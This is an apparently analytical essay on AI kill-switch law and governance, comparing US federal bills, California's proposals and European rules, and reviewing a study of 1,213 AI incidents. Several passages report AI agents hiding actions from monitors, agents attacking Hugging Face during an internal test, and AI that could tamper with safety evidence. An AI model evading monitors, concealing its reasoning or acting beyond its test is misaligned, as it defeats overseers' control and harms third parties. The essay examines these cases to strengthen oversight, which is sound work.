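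The trigger can also be too sensitive. Suppose an agent hid a trivial change to a file from its monitor in March, and the developer fixed the fault within a week. The Secretary could still order a stop in April because an incident has occurred, even though the chance of further harm is now tiny. The only safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That should rule out a full shutdown in this case, but the bill doesn't require any minimum likelihood of future harm.

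It also does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident occurred. This matters most for concealment, which is harder to verify than a deleted database. Officials could argue for weeks about whether a model hid an "intention" or simply left something out of its reasoning.

The credible-risk trigger is better suited to emergencies because it covers harm that hasn't happened yet. It also ties the measure to how severe and immediate the danger is, so weak evidence could justify slowing a model down without justifying a shutdown. If the Secretary wrote a rule requiring companies to use these measures, the government could act before an incident, because the bill lets the Attorney General go to court over a violation that is "about to occur". But it's doubtful that a provision about technical capability allows the Secretary to write such a rule.

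The definition is also so broad that people reading incident reports could overlook a serious one among the trivial ones. A company must report each covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Suppose a large developer's agents make 100 million runs a day, and in one run out of every 100,000 an agent pursues a goal that nobody intended. The company would owe the department 1,000 reports a day, nearly all of them about trivial mistakes. The Secretary couldn't fix this in the annual update, which covers the definitions of the companies and the technology but not the definition of an incident.

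### Appeals and penalties

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if there is no answer, the request counts as refused. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company hears anything. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review it.

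This is a clearer process than Anthropic had in June, when the letter lifting the controls gave it no right to a hearing if the government reimposed them. The House bill also requires the Secretary to report every order to Congress, including the finding behind it. But it doesn't specify when an order expires, what the company has to prove to get its system back, or who decides, so a suspension could last much longer than the 18 days in June without anybody having to justify it again.

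The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the ordinary duties, such as maintaining the four capacities, and up to $20 million for each day it violates the emergency provisions. Either fine requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Minor or technical violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

How much a fine deters depends on the company's size. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine of $20 million is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch off its main product. The Attorney General could still ask a federal court to order the shutdown, and defying that order would be much more serious than accumulating fines.

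### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

The bill hasn't passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to approve shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, which runs from the November election until the new Congress arrives in January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

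The AI Kill Switch Act also competes with dozens of other bills that members of Congress had introduced by mid-September to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on the same day but takes a different approach. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a bill for audits and transparency reports. These could supply evidence for stopping an AI system but would not give anyone the power to order a stop.

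An updated version would go further, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. It would create an Office of AI Security, set a federal minimum for state AI laws, require companies to report deception by their models, and add civil penalties for near misses. Near misses are often the best warning of an emergency, so reports of them would help whoever sets the threshold. But companies may look less hard for near misses if finding one can lead to a fine.

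On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, and would give the government a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials could use this power before an incident occurred, unlike the power in the AI Kill Switch Act. Bureau of AI objects that the phrase calls for judgment rather than measurement, so officials would have to work out what it means during the emergency. Bureau of AI makes the same objection to California's proposals. The objection is fair. No drafter can list every kind of emergency in advance, but a bill could at least name the factors officials have to weigh, as the draft severity scale for safeguard bypasses does.

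### Requiring a court's approval

Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic later said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Anthropic made a similar proposal to California in a letter dated October 15 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*). Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running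 in an internal test.

Under this arrangement, a false stop requires two mistakes, one by the official who asks for the order and one by the judge who grants it. A missed stop becomes more likely, because the model keeps running while the official gathers enough evidence to persuade a judge. The word "imminent" also excludes some dangers. If someone stole a model's weights and needed six months to build a weapon with the model's help, the catastrophe wouldn't be imminent until long after it was too late to prevent the theft.

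In the same letter, Anthropic agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly. It warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could give false comfort, and favored narrower steps such as shutting off one agent or one customer's access. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, in its recommendations of October 20, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but not court orders to block risky models.

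### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state, but doesn't let the state stop those incidents. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

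After the incidents of the summer, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on September 18, 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective, including a compulsory kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually checking that the switch works. The order itself doesn't require anyone to build one.

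That check is the most useful part of the idea, because a switch that nobody tests can fail without anyone noticing. But the same order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for the organizations that would do the checking, so none is likely to qualify before then.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies prepare verified plans for containing or shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends a power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which is closer to a pause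 in development than to a kill switch.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

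Waiting for a refusal makes false stops less likely, since the company knows its system best and gets the first chance to fix it. But a company can fail to act because it doesn't know anything is wrong. In July, OpenAI didn't know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own until days after Hugging Face had locked them out, so a power that depends on refusal would have been useless until somebody identified the operator.

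Faster reporting might have helped more. If the law had required OpenAI to report the June 27 alert about its agents, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way, and a 48-hour deadline on June 29. But the alert might not have counted as a critical safety incident, and state officials might not have seen more in it than OpenAI's staff did. In his order, Newsom did ask the agency to consider adding more kinds of loss of control to the definition of such an incident.

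How well the demonstration requirement works depends on who watches. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Newsom will leave office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Meanwhile, the state can sue after harm has occurred. In the week of the report, its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

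The American proposals would handle the same situation quite differently. Suppose evaluators find that a popular model can help people break into power-grid controls, but nobody has used it for that yet and the developer thinks the evaluators are wrong. Or suppose an agent hid a harmless action from its monitor.

| Proposal | Dangerous ability, no incident yet | Harmless action hidden from a monitor |
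| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No emergency order | An order is possible, but it has to be proportionate |
| SAFE AI Act outline | An order is possible if the danger is serious and immediate | No order |
| California's report | An order is possible if the state sees an emergency and the developer refuses to act | Almost certainly no order |
| Anthropic's federal draft | An order is possible if a court agrees that catastrophe is imminent | No order |

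The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed text of the four, but it is the only one that gets both cases wrong. It applies when an incident "has occurred", so it leaves out incidents that are about to occur and includes those that no longer pose a danger. Extending the wording to imminent incidents would fix the first case, and requiring a continuing danger would fix the second.

### Europe, Korea and the United Kingdom

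Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This is a duty to build the capacity into the product. Perez points out that it leaves open who may stop the system and when, how to deal with a system that resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. An agent that pays a furniture wholesaler's invoices probably doesn't qualify, although it could lose the company a lot of money.

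The stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act isn't required yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some and August 2, 2028, for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a company can sell a high-risk system in Europe without the stop button.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital services, also has an "emergency shutdown" provision. Perez cites it, along with the European stop button and the AI Kill Switch Act, as evidence that lawmakers still think of stopping mainly as a technical feature, even though somebody also has to decide who uses it and on what grounds.

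The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on September 14 in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes the objection that the country would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British switch could do little about a model running in an American data center, but it could protect people in Britain from systems that companies run domestically.

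### How few laws require a stop

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how the parties involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve afterward, or when the system may run again.

He examined AI incidents where a stop was possible but nobody made one, and asked whether the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. His analysis suggests the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the result depends on their classifications as well as on what people had reported. If it's right, giving officials the power to order a stop would do little about agents until companies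 can carry one out.

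## Whether a kill switch amounts to governance

A law can require a company to build a kill switch and can name the official who may order its use. In an emergency, that official may still not order it, or may order it for the wrong reasons. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

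Perez divides the subject into four questions: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. He also wants the law to settle how people can contest a stop, and who is responsible when one fails, comes too late or was unjustified. If we add proof that the switch works, his questions suggest six conditions. A kill switch is part of governance, and not only a piece of equipment, if:

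- a named person or body has the authority to use it
- a threshold, stated in advance, tells that person how much evidence is enough
- that person can get the evidence, even if the system's owner would rather keep it private
- someone independent has checked that the switch works
- people harmed by a wrong decision can have it reviewed
- whoever should have ordered a stop and didn't is liable for the result

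A small company can meet these conditions without a new law. At the furniture wholesaler, the financial controller would have the authority to stop the agent, with a named deputy. The threshold would be five payments to new accounts in an hour, and the evidence would come from the bank's log. The company's outside auditor would watch a drill twice a year. A supplier whose payments had stopped could appeal to the managing director, and the wholesaler would compensate anyone who lost money because the controller ignored an alarm. These rules fit on one page because the wholesaler runs the agent and bears most of the losses. Meeting the conditions is much harder when a large developer runs the system and strangers are at risk.

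### Who sees the danger and who can stop it

Perez argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice, and that calling it a "switch" obscures most of the work involved. A person beside an escalator can see a danger and stop the escalator. On a railway, a passenger may know about a fire that the driver hasn't noticed, while only the driver and the controllers know where the other trains are. With an AI agent, the developer, the business using it and the companies whose computers it runs on can each stop only part of the system, and nobody has legal authority over all of it.

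The July attack fits this description well. Hugging Face saw the danger but had no control over the agents. OpenAI had control but didn't know the agents were its own until days after Hugging Face had locked them out, so a faster switch at OpenAI would have made no difference before then.

Colgan and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both complaints can be right, because stopping a system requires both authority and technical means. Perez tried to determine empirically which is missing more often.

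### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex both read the reports on each of the remaining 1,400 and separately judged whether an AI system was central to the harm, what stopped the harm, if anything, and whether anything could have if nothing did. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

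| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private organization | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80 percent of the incidents. In the rest, an institution usually stopped it, and only 13 percent of the stops were automatic. This seems to support Perez's theory, but the database leaves out most cases in which an automatic stop prevented the harm, because few people report harm that was avoided.

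The 80 percent also includes many harms that were over before anybody could have intervened. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white truck that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a child, even though both came after the injury.

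Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classified 340 as cases where someone could have used an available stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. He calls this gap technical if somebody would have had to invent or build the means, and legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

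| | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The table appears to support Perez for most harms, and Colgan and colleagues for agents and for physical harm. But the agents in this study are mostly machines that move. Of the 30 technical gaps among agents, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents like the one that pays the wholesaler's invoices. Six cases are too few to show that software agents generally lack a technical means of being stopped, which would be surprising, since an operator can often revoke an agent's credentials in seconds. The database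 also ends before the July attack. Only two of its 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped, and one of those was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 percent on what stopped the system, and in 60 percent on whether a stop had been possible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases have the same answer, as they do here.

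Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 incidents where the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the hard cases, and changed the answer in five.

Despite all this, the finding that nothing stopped most of these systems still holds. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop. If Perez had settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall figure would have risen to about 86 percent. Neither check accounts for unreported incidents, so the rate for all AI failures could be quite different.

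The split between legal and technical gaps is much less reliable. Perez has no agreement figure for it because he recorded it only after resolving the models' disagreements. He also told the models to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he thought the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that no software can reliably screen out deepfakes would call many of these cases technical.

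Perez tested this by reversing 78 cases that the rule had settled, which lowered the legal share from 80 percent to no less than 68 percent. But the rule appeared in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 were technical, the legal share would be 41 percent. That is an extreme assumption, since a platform can usually take down a fake video once someone has identified it. Still, the "mostly legal" finding depends heavily on one coding rule, and any use of the 80 percent figure should mention that rule.

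### The case for having a last resort ready

Lieu defends his bill by arguing that there is now no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His co-sponsor, Moran, says AI should keep advancing but control requires "achievable policy", according to Roll Call. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* compares the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake.

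They are right that nobody can build a good switch during an emergency. In June, Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign users and no time to build one, so it cut off everyone. But this argument shows only that a switch is necessary, not that it is enough. The escalator at Davis station had a working stop button. OpenAI could have halted its hacking test after the alert in June, but its staff advised against it. Lieu's complaint that no risk thresholds exist also applies partly to his own bill, which doesn't specify how sure officials must be before they order a stop.

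Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower suggestion to the BBC in September. He said that many companies, including Anthropic, already have ways to shut their systems down, and that society may want rules about them in future (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*). If many companies already have a switch, a law that only required them to have one wouldn't change much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Jack Clark* that the question is whether every AI lab should have a switch that outsiders can check.

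Reports of the interview differ on what outsiders would do. Anadolu Ajansı refers to a switch that a third party could use, while PCW Plus' *Az Anthropic szerint minden AI-ba kell egy KillSwitch* refers to one that a third party could test. An outside tester can find out whether the switch works, but the company remains free not to use it. Letting an outsider use the switch would allow them to overrule the company, but it would also create another set of credentials for an attacker to steal. Testing seems clearly worthwhile, since OpenAI had every means of stopping its agents in July and still took nine days to find all the running versions of the model family involved.

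### Policies, metaphors and accountability

Kahana, of Stanford Law School, thinks a switch works only if the company has decided in advance how it will respond. Knight Capital's experience supports his view, since its staff had no procedure for halting the order system and its runaway trading lasted 45 minutes. But a policy can be clear and still have no effect. Pilots, for example, usually ignore the rule that they must abandon an unstable landing approach, so a company also needs someone who will notice when people ignore its policy.

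Dylan Baker, who calls the idea of a single switch reductive, is right about AI as a whole, because no one switch could cover so many connected technologies. But a particular company could still have a reliable way to stop a particular agent. Baker and Kahana agree more than their language suggests. Hall reports that both consider better monitoring essential for catching incidents early.

A more practical worry is that having a kill switch makes people careless about other safeguards. Writing for the Governance Institute of Australia, Popovski argues in *AI kill switch no silver bullet* that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability. He would keep the switch as a last resort and have boards approve a statement of authority for each agent, listing the decisions it may make, those it must refer upward and those it must leave to people. He also argues that each agent should have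 only the access it needs, and that the organization using it should take responsibility instead of passing it up the supply chain to the developer.

His advice would have protected the wholesaler better than any switch. If the invoice agent had never had permission to change suppliers' bank details, the nine forged notices would have had no effect. Popovski gives no evidence that companies with a switch neglect prevention, but there is some reason to expect it. Perez cites Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by requiring oversight that people couldn't provide. An untested kill switch could similarly make a company feel safer than it is.

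Popovski's point about the supply chain is only partly right. The wholesaler decides what its agent may do, so it should answer for that. But it can't inspect the model and wouldn't know if the developer had released a version with a dangerous fault. Better management at Hugging Face also couldn't have stopped OpenAI from running its test. Each party should be responsible for what it controls, so the developer should answer for what only it can see or stop.

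### Whether anyone would use it

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, raises a more basic objection. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", even when a switch is trivial to build, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by suspending a model for a day, including $15 million in business that would go to its rivals. Society doesn't lose that $15 million, so a false stop costs it only $5 million. Suppose also that a missed emergency would do $10 billion of damage and the developer expects to pay for a tenth of it. By the cost rule for thresholds, stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance of an emergency passes 0.05 percent, but for the developer only once it passes about 2 percent, roughly 40 times as high.

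Liability narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, its threshold would drop to 0.2 percent. That is still four times too high, because the developer counts the business it would lose to rivals. The developer might also be unable to pay $10 billion, in which case liability beyond what it could pay would have no effect.

The record is less bleak than Vermeer's remark suggests. The most common kind of stop in Perez's study was a decision by a company or other private organization. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day when it began posting racist messages in 2016. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the company's highest risk level. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February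 and frozen some of its training environments in April.

Companies evidently do stop when the public is already angry or when no customer will notice. But the hard case is a popular product that may be dangerous when nobody outside the company knows it. The 340 incidents where nobody used an available stop are some evidence that people hesitate, although Perez put many borderline cases in that category.

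One response is to make every company stop under the same conditions. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports Clark's view that no company in the wider AI race wants to slow down alone. A common rule removes the disadvantage of stopping first when all the leading models have the same dangerous ability. It doesn't help when only one company's model has a fault, since its rivals can keep selling theirs.

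Voluntary agreements are also hard to enforce. Perez describes the coalition of companies that formed to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. A participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would quit.

The other response is to let an outsider order the stop. Officials don't lose sales by suspending a model, but they have to know about the danger, and the developer usually knows first. California and Connecticut forbid the largest developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to accept independent evaluators with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Such evaluations would help a great deal, but no law requires them, and they depend on contracts that the companies themselves negotiate.

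Even an evaluator inside the company may depend on evidence that an AI system produced. Anthropic's safety policy warns that AI that could hide evidence may eventually do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and it recommends "very high evidentiary standards". Perez replies that a standard of evidence, however high, is a poor defense against a system that can tamper with the evidence. Records that the system can't alter would be a better defense.

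### Whether a government would misuse it

Giving the power to an official creates the opposite danger. Hundreds of millions of people get information from a few companies' models. A government that can switch off a model for safety could also do so to silence criticism of itself, help a better-connected rival company, or punish a developer whose chief executive has annoyed a minister.

Governments can already stop AI services because of the content those services generate. Perez describes China's rules as built for information control. Under China's 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. In the United States, some people suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Officials denied this, but they hadn't published a threshold or their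 evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was an honest mistake or a pretext.

Congress may still have reason to create the power. In June, the government stopped two models without any kill-switch law, using export rules that gave Anthropic no hearing beforehand. A dedicated law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal could make misuse harder, but only if Congress also prevented officials from using export law instead. Otherwise, they could choose whichever route had fewer safeguards.

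Perez would require each order to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and set conditions for restarting. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency proved again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. The time limit has a precedent in the US Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order without going to court first, but for at most sixty days. A few days would be more suitable for a widely used AI model. In June, when the withdrawal lasted 18 days, a three-day limit would have forced the government to justify itself on June 15.

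Time limits can't prevent a short stop at a critical moment, such as the last three days before an election. To guard against that, the law should forbid stopping a model because of the opinions it expresses, and a judge should be available within hours to review the order. The review could happen after the order takes effect, so it wouldn't delay a stop in a real emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of triggering incident, none of which concerns opinions. But one of them, a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended, is so broad that a large developer might have to report a thousand trivial cases a day. An official looking for a pretext could use any of these cases. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but the president appoints all three, so this is little protection against a president who wants to punish a company.

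People who distrust their government may still prefer that it not have this power. That is reasonable if they think catastrophic failures are unlikely or that companies will deal with them. But it leaves the decision to companies that have an interest in waiting.

### Applying the six conditions

The table compares a large developer's internal switch with two American proposals, the House bill and the recommendations that California's government published in November.

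| Condition | Developer's internal switch | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named authority | Company staff | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state, if the developer refuses to act |
| Stated threshold | None published for models already running | A listed incident has occurred, with no standard of proof | An emergency, still to be defined in law |
| Obtainable evidence | The best available, apart from gaps in monitoring | Mainly the company's own reports | Faster reports, perhaps with auditors whom the state assigns |
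| Proof that it works | Mostly the company's word | No drills; a check after an order | A demonstration by the developer |
| Review of wrong decisions | None that outsiders can demand | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Depends on the bill that legislators write |
| Liability for not acting | Lawsuits after harm | Fines for disobeying an order | Lawsuits after harm, plus whatever legislators add |

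The internal switch is the fastest of the three, and the people who control it know the most. But the company that judges the danger also runs the system and earns money from it. Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but none provides for halting a model that is already running. The companies may have private procedures for this, but outsiders can't hold them to rules that aren't public.

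The House bill is strongest on authority and review, and California's proposal is strongest on proof. Combining them would come fairly close to governance, because officials could order a stop, developers would have shown in advance that they can carry it out, and a court could reverse the order.

All three are weak on liability for failing to act. Under the House bill, a company faces its heaviest fines if it defies an order, but it has no clear duty to stop a dangerous system before an order arrives. This gives the company a reason to wait, even though it will usually know about the danger before the government does. A duty to act on a credible risk would correct this, provided the law also protected companies that stop a system in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Without that protection, they would be liable for stopping unnecessarily as well as for failing to stop. The duty should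 fall on the company, not the on-call engineer. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it.

Officials can also fail to act, and such failures are easy to miss. The House bill requires the Secretary to tell Congress about every order, but it doesn't require a report when the Secretary decides against one. Companies and agencies could record each serious request for a stop that they refuse, with the evidence they had and their reasons. Such a record would have included OpenAI's decision in June not to halt its test. After a few years, reviewers could see how many refusals had led to harm, which would help whoever sets the next threshold.
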